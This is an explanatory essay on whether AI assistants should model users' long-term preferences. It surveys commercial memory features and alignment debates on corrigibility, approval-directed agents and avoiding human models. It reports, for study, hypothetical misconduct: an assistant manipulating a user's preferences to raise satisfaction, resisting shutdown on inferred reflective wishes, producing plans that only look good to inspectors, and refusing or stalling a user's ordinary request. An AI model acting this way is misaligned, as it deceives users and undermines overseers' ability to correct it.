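# Whether AI systems should model their users' preferences over long horizons

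## What it means to model a user over a long horizon

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini models its user whenever it predicts what that person thinks, wants or will do. Every assistant does this to some extent, because even a short request ("something quick for dinner") requires a guess about the person who typed it. Early chatbots started afresh with each conversation, but the main assistants now keep information about their users between conversations, potentially for years. The question of whether they should model users' preferences over the long term used to be mostly theoretical, but is now practical. An assistant can act on what its user wants now, or it can build a lasting model of the user and act on what it predicts they will want, or would want on reflection, months or years ahead. Some researchers would restrict such modelling to keep people in control of the systems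 that serve them, while others think an assistant that ignores the long term serves people badly.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Suppose she sets the rule in January and wants a burger in June.

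Placing the order would override the rule Alice set in January, when she foresaw this evening and asked for help with it, but refusing would override what she wants now, in June, as an adult who is hungry. The rule may also have been a bad one, or the reason for it may no longer apply. Perhaps her health has improved since January and she never mentioned it.

Carroll and colleagues then describe a worse case, in which the company trained the assistant to maximise Alice's satisfaction over the long run. During training, soothing her worries about her health scored better than endlessly encouraging good habits, so the assistant soothes her and goes along with the fast food. Alice ends up content. Her satisfaction is real and she endorses how she got there, though in January she would have been horrified. This kind of reward structure creates an influence incentive, meaning that the system scores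 higher by changing what the user wants.

### Storing, inferring and looking ahead

Alice's case involves three design choices that people often treat as one.

The company has to decide what the system stores about her between conversations. This stored profile might contain the sentence she typed in January, every meal she has ordered since, or nothing.

Modeling Alice over a long horizon also requires deciding what to infer about her wants. A system could conclude from the same list of orders that she loves burgers, that she is struggling with a diet, or that she has given the diet up. It can infer the wrong thing even if it stores every order accurately. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), who runs Google's Gemini app, writes that the assistant might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume he loves golf, when he goes only because he loves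 his son.

The optimisation horizon is how far into the future consequences count when a company trains a system to choose its actions, or when the system chooses them. With a horizon of a single step, only Alice's response to the next reply counts. Researchers call an agent with such a short horizon myopic. With a horizon of a year, her blood pressure next winter might count, and so might her renewing her subscription, depending on what the company decided to reward.

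Memory looks backward and the horizon looks forward, so a designer can limit either one alone. An assistant could keep every word Alice has typed for two years, use it to leave the onions off her burger, and still earn its reward entirely from how well the next reply serves her. One of the tests in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 post on ChatGPT's memory, has roughly this shape. The model gets a prompt that it can answer well only by recalling a fact about the user, and it earns a reward if its reply uses the fact correctly. The fact may be very old, but the score depends on one reply. (This is a test of memory only. Other parts of a model's training have rewards of their own.)

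A system can also have a long horizon without storing anything about the user, though this case is easier to overlook. For example, developers might train an assistant on which replies brought users back over the following three months, but have it delete everything when Alice closes the window. The assistant would still have learned habits that bring people like her back over three months, and soothing them may well be one of those habits. Deleting her data would not shorten that horizon, because it was set in training.

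Inference is also independent of the other two. An assistant could keep the January sentence word for word and draw no conclusions from it. It could also keep nothing and still guess from the wording of a single message that Alice is tired and will regret the burger by morning.

In practice, a richer profile makes long-range predictions easier, and good predictions make a long horizon more effective. But a rule against storing information about a user still allows a system to infer it, and rules against storing or inferring information don't limit the horizon. Limits on storage, inference and the horizon therefore each need their own argument.

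### Principals and preferences

A principal is a person or organization that an AI system acts for and takes direction from. Alice is one, but usually not the only one. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. OpenAI likewise describes a chain of command that includes the company, outside developers and users. If Alice uses her assistant through a food-delivery app, the app's owner is also a principal and has its own preferences about what she orders.

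Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their statements, choices or feedback. Alice supplies all three, and they conflict. Her stated preferences are what she tells the assistant, first that she wants to avoid fast food and later that she wants a burger. Her short-term preferences are what she wants the system to do next. These presumably also include keeping her informed and in control, so she would want to know if the assistant had quietly started listing salads first. Her preferences on reflection are what she would want after enough time, information and thought, and no one, including Alice, can look them up.

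A user's preferences on reflection may depend on who prompts the reflection, so they may not settle which preferences an assistant should follow. The essay *Humans are not agents* gives the example of a person who doesn't want to live past a hundred, but who also wants, each year, to be alive the next year. Always following the yearly wish would keep the person alive forever, so the two wishes conflict. Which one the person would choose on reflection depends on which of two philosophers they meet first. One argues for following long-term preferences and the other for following short-term ones, and the person will permanently adopt the first view they hear. Whoever schedules the person's meetings therefore decides which wish they endorse. An assistant that chooses which article about dieting Alice reads first has the same power on a smaller scale. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways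 of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found flaws in all eight.

Corrigibility means accepting and supporting correction, redirection and shutdown by one's principals. A corrigible assistant lets Alice cancel the January rule and does nothing to make cancelling it hard, though it may tell her that it thinks she is making a mistake. Anthropic similarly asks Claude not to actively undermine the people with proper authority to check it, but does not ask for blind obedience. This mainly concerns the power to correct or stop the model itself. Anthropic adds that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever a user says, so refusing a request for a burger would not by itself be a breach. Anthropic also asks Claude to care about users' deep interests and to treat them as adults who can work out what is good for them. These two aims conflict in Alice's June request.

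### How an assistant comes to know its user

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It works from the text it is given, and what AI companies call memory is mostly text that their software adds to that input. In the simplest case, the input is the conversation so far. If Alice mentions her blood pressure, the model can use that fact ten messages later, but not in a new chat.

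Saved memories were the first step beyond this. ChatGPT got them in April 2024. They were short notes that the system wrote during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI says the notes went stale. In April 2025 it added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past chats and writes a description of the user without being asked. A much stronger version became the core of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. It updates its entries over time, so in August a trip planned for July is recorded as one the user has taken. OpenAI wants the system to pick up instructions about how to reply, stated constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences. For example, someone who lives near San Francisco presumably wants local restaurants, which is already a very mild inference. According to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, OpenAI has since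 extended the system beyond the paying American users who got it first, and ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026.

Claude files what it saves under individual topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version, which a few organisations still have, writes a single summary and updates it every 24 hours. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, and software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Meta AI remembers certain details that people share with it in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025).

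Connected apps can add the most to an assistant's model of a user, because they hold things the user never told it. Google's Personal Intelligence feature links Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward describes asking Gemini for his tyre size while queuing at a tyre shop. It suggested all-weather tyres as one option, citing family road trips it had found in his photos, and then read his number plate off another picture. ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps, as can Apple's assistant, which searches messages, emails and photos (Kumari, *AI memory explained*). With access to her inbox, Alice's assistant could learn about the burgers from her receipts.

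### What users can see and switch off

Much of this is on unless the user turns it off. Anthropic enables memory by default for Claude's individual plans. Google did the same when it launched Gemini's memory in Britain, according to *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, but Gemini connects to other apps only if the user chooses.

For somebody like Alice, the products differ most in how they handle health. Claude does not store health or other sensitive topics unless the user opts in. Google aims for Gemini to avoid proactive assumptions about health while still discussing it if asked. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information may be saved to memory if the user shares it. Whether Alice's assistant faces a dilemma in June may therefore depend on a privacy setting. With Claude's default, the January rule would probably never have been stored,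 so the assistant would have nothing to weigh against the burger.

All three companies let users inspect and correct at least part of what their systems store. ChatGPT has a memory summary, which OpenAI says is incomplete, and Claude has an editable list of topics. Gemini gained an editable summary in late 2026, though only for paying subscribers in the United States, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Users can also keep a conversation out of memory by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude. Kumari quotes Sriram Subramanya, who runs a software company, on other layers that users often cannot see, including the numerical representations that some systems use to personalise replies and the records they keep in logs.

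Deleting things is more awkward than it looks:

- In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact and leaves the source where it was. To remove the fact, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any copy in the summary, archived chats, files or connected apps.
- In Claude, deleting a conversation leaves the memory entries that came from it. Pausing memory keeps everything for later, while resetting it wipes everything for good.
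- In Gemini, switching memory off stops new entries and keeps the old ones. If the fact came from a connected app, Google tells users to delete the chats and also disconnect the app, since either one alone leaves a way back.

Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude agora lembram de você* (2026) points out that switching memory off does not necessarily erase the chat history or change whether the company may train on it.

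These settings mostly control storage, and some let the user correct an inference. None of them controls the optimisation horizon, which the company sets when it decides what to reward. Alice can delete everything in her profile and still be using a system whose training counted consequences months later, and no menu will show her this.

### Four designs

The arguments about long-term modelling mostly concern four designs, which differ in what the assistant predicts about Alice and when it may use the prediction.

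| Design | What the assistant works from | What happens to the June order |
|---|---|---|
| No human model | The literal order, with no predictions about Alice | It goes through, unless a filter that Alice set herself blocks it |
| Short-term preferences only | What Alice wants done next, including her wish to stay informed and in control | It goes through, perhaps with a reminder of the January rule |
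| Long-term model, used only on instruction | Predictions of what Alice will want later or on reflection, which the assistant consults when she asks | It goes through, unless the January rule still counts as an instruction |
| Long-term model, acted on unasked | The same predictions, which the assistant consults whenever they seem relevant | The assistant may argue, stall, suggest a salad or refuse |

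A human model is any part of an AI system that predicts what people think, want, approve of or do. Taken strictly, this definition covers nearly every chatbot, so the design without a human model is better suited to narrow tools. The design that serves only short-term preferences is close to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an act-based agent, which pursues no long-term goal of its own or of its user's. Such a system can still have a long memory. For example, if a user tells Gemini once that they are lactose intolerant, it uses that fact to avoid milk when they ask for suggestions later.

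Using a long-term model only when the user instructs it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when her instructions conflict. In January, Alice asked the assistant to take the long view and hold to it against her later self. If the newest instruction always takes precedence, she can never bind herself, which was the point of her request. But following the January instruction means refusing a direct order from the assistant's principal because of something she said five months ago.

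An assistant can also act unasked in small ways. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. According to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, it then linked both his crowded schedule and a bad day at work to the divorce. It also kept bringing up his wish to lose weight, which he had mentioned to it. This was a crude long-term model, if it was one at all, but the assistant acted on a guess about what he needed and left it to him to tell it to stop.

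## Arguments for limiting what an AI models about people

In the 2010s, before chatbots could remember personal details about their users, Paul Christiano argued against having AI systems guess what their users ultimately want. He worried about what a system much more capable than its user would do if its guess were slightly wrong, and he proposed building systems that don't aim at ultimate wants at all. In 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant went further and called for research on powerful systems that don't model people.

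### Agents that serve the next step

Christiano describes three kinds of act-based agents. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of. An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner infers the user's current subgoals and takes the actions the user would prefer given those subgoals. His examples of subgoals are getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone and fixing one bug without adding new ones. A narrow value learner may correct mistakes that the user would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't replace the user's short-term goals with very different ones to better serve the user's long-term values.

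The designs would handle Alice's June order slightly differently, but none would refuse it. An imitation learner would place the order as she would word it. An approval-directed agent might leave out the large fries if it predicts that she'd be pleased to see them gone. A narrow value learner might mention the January rule in case she has forgotten it.

In Arbital's *Act based agents*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, Christiano uses a chess move to show how many preferences can bear on a single act. Someone whose machine is choosing the move may think castling looks best. They also want to keep the bishop, win the game, have people respect their research team, and live a fulfilling life. Preferences can also be narrower than the move and concern each step of the reasoning that produces it. An act-based agent should work somewhere near the castling end of this range. Several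 things change between the two ends, including how feasible it is to learn the preference and how much damage an error does, so Christiano says he isn't sure what the key difference is, and this uncertainty later led to a long argument.

### Why a rough grasp of the user might be enough

A designer who wants a machine to pursue a user's long-term good has to understand that good correctly. Christiano claims that the designer of an act-based agent can be quite wrong about the user and still avoid disaster. Even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that a user wouldn't approve of the machine killing them, wouldn't do it themselves, and wouldn't find that it served any of their current purposes. He pictures the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape in which "a massive crater" of good-enough behaviour surrounds the right answer. A system anywhere in the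 crater asks its user what to do and doesn't manipulate them, so the user can correct its remaining mistakes.

Some researchers had argued that almost any goal-directed agent would resist changes to its goals, since an agent with new goals would stop pursuing the old ones, and that designers would need a special mechanism to remove this resistance. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argues that act-based agents, which act on people's short-term preferences, are generally an exception. Those preferences include some about the agent itself, such as that it stop when told to. When the overseer (the person supervising the agent) presses the off button, "It turns off because that's what the overseer prefers." Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly, for a system that accepts correction and also helps its users find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it is doing, clarify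 their own preferences and keep control of their resources.

Christiano contrasts this with an agent that holds the overseer's long-term values, as well as it could infer them, and accepts correction only because correction usually serves those values. Suppose it infers that Alice cares about her health slightly more than she really does. When she tries to fix the error, their goals already conflict, and the agent concludes that she is mistaken. He expects even a slight divergence to turn the agent and its overseer into adversaries. He makes the same objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it by interacting with them, because the model it learns with will inevitably be somewhat wrong.

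This is his main argument against acting on a long-range model of a person. It concerns what the system optimises, so it is not an objection to a long memory that the system uses only for the task at hand.

Christiano also thinks small errors should shrink. Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's preferences would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it can tell that the overseer would like the approximation to get better. Many different starting points therefore lead to the same place, and he calls this a "broad basin of attraction". Small mistakes in AI development would then do little harm. He admits that the picture is a simplification and that some small changes to a system would certainly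 push it out of the basin.

The argument depends on the claim that a system can easily predict that people don't want it to deceive them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested that this is easy only by human standards. Christiano replied that judging whether a described plan misleads somebody is objectively easier than devising a strategically deceptive plan. That seems right when one can see the whole plan, but less so in Carroll and colleagues' example of the assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health, where no single reply misleads her and the harm comes from months of replies.

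Yudkowsky had a further worry, about capability. A system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people and then, on reconsidering the same principle with more intelligence, do something extreme. He would not rely on corrigibility that people can't formalise and check themselves. Christiano expects the opposite trend, since smarter systems predict their overseers better, although he sets aside the question of whether the predictor stays reliable in situations unlike its training. He grants that learned corrigibility is no protection against that kind of failure. (Max Harms, who agrees with much of this, doubts that corrigibility will emerge from serving local preferences, and would have developers train for it directly.)

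One drawback, which Christiano acknowledges on Arbital, is that act-based agents "only have as much foresight as the user," though he thinks this is partly why they are robust. For such a system to act wisely, its user has to be wise and roughly its intellectual peer. He considers this less demanding than it sounds, because users can get help from other act-based agents, spend days evaluating a decision that an AI made in seconds, and delegate to people they trust, as they already do with Google's engineers. He also intends the approach as a stopgap, to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is now.

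Until then, the system doesn't take an action unless people can understand how it helps them achieve their goals. Alice's assistant may know a lot about salt and blood pressure, and it can tell her, since she would presumably want to know, but it can't act on that knowledge in ways she doesn't understand. Whether this restriction is a drawback or the main benefit depends on how good Alice's judgement is, and on how much worse it would be for the assistant to misjudge her than for her to make a bad choice about dinner.

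### The dispute over "short-term"

The foresight problem gets much worse if other people's systems don't share the restriction. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and people control 99%. The assumption, whose name comes from game theory, is that people with AI help can gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does. If so, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. This influence has to be *flexible*, meaning that people can decide later what to do with it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

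Wei Dai, who had long been questioning Christiano about his proposals, objected in the comments. He argued that users make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist pursuing their true goals would not. An AI that respects those mistakes for the sake of corrigibility will do worse than one that understands the goals and plans for them directly, and hostile systems will exploit the difference. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He would know that his opponent was taking up better positions, but could do nothing about it short of handing every decision to an AI of his own that plays to win, regardless of his ideas about how to do so.

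Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something more like a request to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, or better still a request to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want." He didn't mean an instruction to start a car company because car companies are said to be profitable.

This looked to Dai like a different proposal. The AI in the earlier writings did tasks such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, while this one gathered influence on someone's behalf. He suspected that because "short-term" was vague, Christiano could use it to mean very narrow preferences when arguing that his systems were safe and much broader ones when arguing that they could compete.

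Christiano replied that he had meant the narrow designs only as candidates for one training step in iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a larger scheme in which people with AI helpers train a series of increasingly capable systems. The system that people finally deploy would learn from an overseer smarter than itself. He also said that corrigibility is about short-term preferences *on reflection*, meaning what a person would want to happen soon if they had thought about it long and well. He included reflection because users often can't tell whether they are in control of a situation, so a preference for being in control makes little sense if it covers only what they would say right now. He conceded that the Arbital page had mistakenly used "narrow" for what he now called short-term.

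Another commenter, Issa Rice, was confused and listed six ways a preference can be short or long, then asked Christiano to fill in the list.

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| What the system evaluates | The next action | Outcomes, measured against a goal | Short |
| Reflection | What the person says now | What they would say after much more thought | Long |
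| Search | A limited look at consequences | A search that turns up interesting consequences | Left open |
| Reading of the wish | Whatever the person wants, under that description | The particular thing they in fact want | Left open |
| Checking | The person understands the reasons unaided | The person can evaluate the reasons through a procedure, with AI help | Left open |

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, then raised an objection similar to the example of Alice's burger. If the preferences concern only the near future, he argued, a corrigible AI should conclude that people want candy and junk food, because on reflection they like the taste and avoid it only because of what happens later. Christiano replied that he hadn't meant that. His preferences are about what happens soon, but he ranks the possibilities by their consequences, including distant ones.

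That answer does bring long-term modelling back in. An assistant built this way has to ask what Alice would want for dinner tonight if she thought it through, with next winter's blood pressure in view, and it can't answer without a long-range model of Alice. A comment under Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* illustrates the point with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move that its neural network suggests at a glance, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it settles on after an enormous search. A reply made this exact. If the program is reasonable, its short-term preference on reflection is the function

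P(I win the game | I make this move),

which is the probability of winning given each possible next move. The program still chooses one move at a time, but the rest of the game goes into the value of every option. The optimisation horizon that Christiano had seemed to shorten has come back as a matter of inference.

Further down the strategy-stealing thread, Christiano says that estimating a person's values and then optimising for those is much worse than optimising for what the person wants. He adds that one natural way to get people what they want is to reach a good position and then ask them. Such a system keeps options open and lets the person decide what sort of life to use them for. This restriction is real and probably valuable, but it limits commitment to distant ends and no longer limits modelling, so a company couldn't cite it as a reason to keep thin profiles of its users.

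The new reading also weakens the safety argument. A system with a vague understanding of people can know that Alice wants the cancel button to work, but not what she would want after a year's reflection. Researchers at MIRI introduced corrigibility so that somebody could always physically shut a system down. Dai argues that an agent that serves preferences on reflection might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist the user's attempt to switch it off. The agent could correctly learn that the user *currently* wants it to be corrigible, Dai points out, and still be wrong about what the user would want on reflection. Dai also thinks it is misleading to call such a system corrigible to its user, because in practice it would serve a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and even government agencies.

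Christiano accepted that whether an act-based agent is corrigible depends on what people would want on reflection, but added that people may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases for robustness, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection. This looks like the best fix available. The assistant would take a few of Alice's wishes at face value (stop, undo that, tell me the truth), however good the argument that she would change her mind on reflection, and would consider her reflective preferences everywhere else. The crater argument would still apply to the cases where it was most plausible. But safety would now come from a rule that designers impose, whereas the original idea was attractive because safety followed automatically from serving people's preferences.

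### Judging plans by today's approval

Dai's objections haven't ended interest in the approval-directed version. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) tries to salvage it from the rest of Christiano's programme. He doesn't believe IDA would ever produce very powerful systems, but he thinks the underlying idea may have merit, and he explains it with an analogy that Demski drew in 2018.

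Suppose an engineer builds an agent to maximise the output of a utility function, a piece of code that scores outcomes. The agent can get a very high score by editing the code to return a huge number. The known fix is to have the agent score its plans with the current function. A plan to edit the function then scores poorly, because the edit does little to bring about outcomes that the current function scores highly.

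When a person takes the place of the code, an agent that maximises their evaluation can score very well by deceiving or brainwashing them. The analogous fix is to score plans by the person's current judgement, since someone who hasn't been brainwashed will usually disapprove of a plan to brainwash them.

Having users judge a plan before it is carried out directly addresses the influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' example. The assistant that soothed Alice scored well because the company measured her satisfaction after the soothing had taken effect. Had she judged the plan in January, she would have been horrified and rejected it. The fix is less secure against slow change. By March, Alice is already a little more relaxed about fast food, so she may approve a step she would have rejected in January, and this can repeat through the spring.

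Byrnes thinks people already work this way some of the time. In his example, Alex takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But while Alex is considering the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This gives him a reason to drop the plan, though other motives might outweigh that reason. Byrnes takes this to show that a generally intelligent mind can be motivated by approval in advance without manipulating the people whose approval it values.

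Byrnes leaves two problems open. The first is that no actual person could judge the machine's plans from inside it, because there would be billions or trillions of them, in terms that make sense only within the machine's own model of the world. The machine therefore needs a learned substitute for its supervisor, and Byrnes asks how developers would get one and what happens when it departs from the real person's judgement. The second is that the substitute is limited to what the supervisor knows. If an AI working on nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, the substitute can't evaluate the idea, because the supervisor doesn't know what it means. This is Christiano's foresight problem again, but more severe, because the supervisor's limits now apply to every thought the system has, not only to its finished proposals.

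One reader suggested rewarding the system for explanations that the simulated supervisor can follow, so that new concepts have to connect to familiar ones. Another asked what keeps imagined approval tied to what is actually good, since no feedback corrects it if it drifts. Byrnes offers no solution to either problem and says he doesn't know whether the approach leads to safe AI.

An approval-directed agent leaves out its user's distant goals, but it still needs a detailed model of what the user would object to, and it consults that model constantly. Christiano's and Byrnes's proposals both limit what a system does with its knowledge of people, but they require it to have a good deal of that knowledge.

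### Doing without human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant object to AI systems having knowledge about people, and suggest that researchers put more effort into safe AGI (artificial general intelligence) that doesn't depend on modelling people. Kumar was at DeepMind and Garrabrant at MIRI, which announced the argument in its *February 2019 Newsletter*. They think most practical safety research of the time relied on human models, including iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They also think that developers face this choice early, and that they should either model people very well or not do it at all, depending on whether it is a good idea.

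Their main example is a city that wants an AI to design its mass transit system. Engineers test the AI on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time get sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and metrics. Should they go ahead with the real city?

Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether engineers can trust an AI's plan for a train system depends on whether the AI models people. The engineers can only check whether the plan *looks* good to them. If the AI knows about trains and passenger flows but nothing about engineers, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If it also knows what impresses engineers, it may have found a plan that impresses them but doesn't work, and such plans may be easier to find than ones that do.

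Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of an AI's candidate plans are good, that all the good plans pass inspection, and that one in twenty bad plans also passes by chance. A plan that passes is then good about 69% of the time. If the AI has learned what inspectors like, so that half of its bad plans pass, the figure falls to 18%, even though the inspectors do the same job as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit, and compare it to studying for an exam from past papers. A high score then shows that the student can pass exams, but becomes weaker evidence that they know the material. Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. When engineers reject a flawed plan, fix the AI and try again, they are selecting for systems whose flaws they don't notice. But this selection happens only once per round of debugging, whereas an AI with a human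 model can try to influence its audience constantly.

A reader of the essay quantified the benefit of having safety measures that fail independently. Suppose there are three measures, any one of which is enough to keep an AI safe in an accident, and each works 60% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, the AI stays safe 94% of the time. If they always fail together, it stays safe only 60% of the time, the same as with one measure. Measures that all depend on the same learned model of what people want are likely to be closer to the second case.

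The audit argument also applies fairly directly to personal assistants. If Alice's assistant has learned over two years which tone makes her feel well looked after, that feeling is weaker evidence that it is looking after her well. A company that asks her to rate the assistant's replies has the same problem as the transit engineers.

The opposite remedy is to model the evaluators better. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) address nearly the same problem. People evaluating an AI on complex tasks may give unreliable feedback because they have wrong beliefs about what it did. Lang and Forré propose modelling those beliefs so that a system can interpret the feedback in light of what the evaluator thought was happening. If an engineer approved a transit plan because she believed it included a night service, her approval shouldn't count in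 favour of plans without one. They also analyse when feedback stays ambiguous even with a belief model, and offer a looser condition for cases where nobody has an exact model. This is the "do it very well" option in Kumar and Garrabrant's choice. It could correct what a system learns from unreliable feedback, but it also gives the system a description of what its evaluators fail to see, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant would least like it to have.

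### Bugs, threats and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. Even with a complete theory of safe AI, engineers might implement it wrongly, and a faulty system that models what people care about can fail in worse ways than one that doesn't. Their toy example is a sign error that makes an AI pursue the opposite of its objective. An AI built to solve puzzles would then produce a lot of unsolved puzzles, while one built to satisfy human preferences would pursue what people most want to avoid.

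OpenAI has since had a harmless accident of this kind. While its researchers were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped a second term, which kept the text fluent. The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. The model could produce such text reliably only because it had learned from people which text they considered bad.

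Security is a related problem. If a system accurately represents what people value and cares about it, other actors can gain by threatening those things. (One reader objected that this isn't really a bug, since anyone with goals faces it.)

The boldest claim in Kumar and Garrabrant's essay is that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A good psychological model of people makes it much easier to hide activity from them, get past their security and persuade them. One reader thought this was magical thinking and gave the counterexample of a police data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that the detectives can concentrate on those. The reader argued that nobody would tell the data scientist to stop because the program is too close to one that plans the perfect crime.

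That objection works if "close" means likely to turn into. But in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in February 2021, Garrabrant explained that he was mainly concerned with whether people could look inside a system and tell which of the two it was doing. He thought it might be feasible, after perhaps twenty years of real effort, to distinguish a machine thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a machine that models people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. On this version of the argument, the benefit of banning human models is that inspectors could check whether a system complies. The police program doesn't pose this difficulty because it is small enough for anyone to read. An assistant that has inferred when Alice is tired could use that to keep its reply short or to bring up a subscription at the right moment, and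 its internal representation of her tiredness might look the same either way.

Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative reasons. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might contain a component that pursues goals of its own. They think the second adds only a little risk.

### How would such a system know what to do?

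Proponents of limiting what an AI models about people acknowledge the difficulties. Systems that model people get their idea of useful behaviour from people. Without such a model, somebody has to specify every task exactly, without referring to human wishes, and exact specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. Automating the specification work seems to require a model of people again. Even if the system were a superhuman theorem prover, it would be unclear how to use it to make the future better.

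An AI system can also pick up information about people from its task. Transit systems are for people to use, so it is hard to specify one without modelling passengers at all. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to model humans than one trained on human text and video, which counts somewhat against starting from a language model.

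In his first comment on the essay, Shah made a general argument from the specification problem. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves that number. Twenty bits narrow a million possibilities to about one. The most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits, and such systems will understand people very well, even if no part of them is labelled a human model. Systems restricted to few bits will be limited in how useful they can become. He compared the Siri of the time with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. He thought the research would matter mostly if a single developer got far enough ahead to do without the most useful systems, or if the world agreed not to build them.

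For a personal assistant this seems decisive. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal is far more plausible for a machine that does chemistry.

### What oversight teaches a system about people

In the 2021 conversation Garrabrant defended the chemistry case. He thought it plausible that a highly capable system working in a field like physics would be significantly easier to align than one that models people. He saw a small but real chance that such systems would be enough to get the world through the dangerous period of AI development. Shah, who was doubtful but not dismissive, proposed rating human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task and much less on whether people supply the training feedback. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, already showed that a system near the bottom of the scale could do some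 excellent science.

Garrabrant replied that in schemes like IDA people oversee the work as well as supply answers. Shah agreed, saying that feedback on results can contain almost no information about people, as when it reports whether a protein folds a certain way. But feedback on how the system reasoned its way to a result will be full of human judgement, which the system will pick up, unless there is some neat standard of good reasoning that has nothing to do with humans. Shah guessed that this process feedback might multiply the information about people by ten for a physics system (he said he had made the number up), but would add only about 1% for a sales or marketing system, which already has to know so much about people. He said he hadn't appreciated this when the conversation began.

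Developers who keep a system too ignorant of people to manipulate them also have to stop supervising how it thinks, because the supervision would teach it about its supervisors. They might then have to let it discover its own methods of reasoning through something like evolution, and Garrabrant agreed that the result could be alien and hard to understand. This point was first raised as an objection to human oversight, but Shah later summarized it as the main argument against banning models of people.

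Shah thought keeping an AI ignorant of humans might be an acceptable tradeoff for a system somewhat smarter than people, because it would struggle to plot against them. He was much more afraid of the approach for more capable systems. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the world, including humans. It could learn very fast, and nobody would have trained it to help people.

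Shah and Garrabrant did not reach agreement. Shah wouldn't put resources into the approach, though he was happy to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant thought the two risks differ in kind and wasn't satisfied with anybody's plan, so he thought researchers should keep exploring both. They disagreed largely because Shah, unlike Garrabrant, expects human supervision of an AI's reasoning to be good enough that some knowledge of people does no great harm.

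### An approved list of models of minds

Yudkowsky proposes a partial limit. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that models minds in no more detail than some approved class of models permits. ("Genie" is Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user.) Such an AI could be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology, which Yudkowsky thinks would be enough for some very important achievements. He considers this one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless, but he calls it very severe and says that most of the work on corrigibility would remain.

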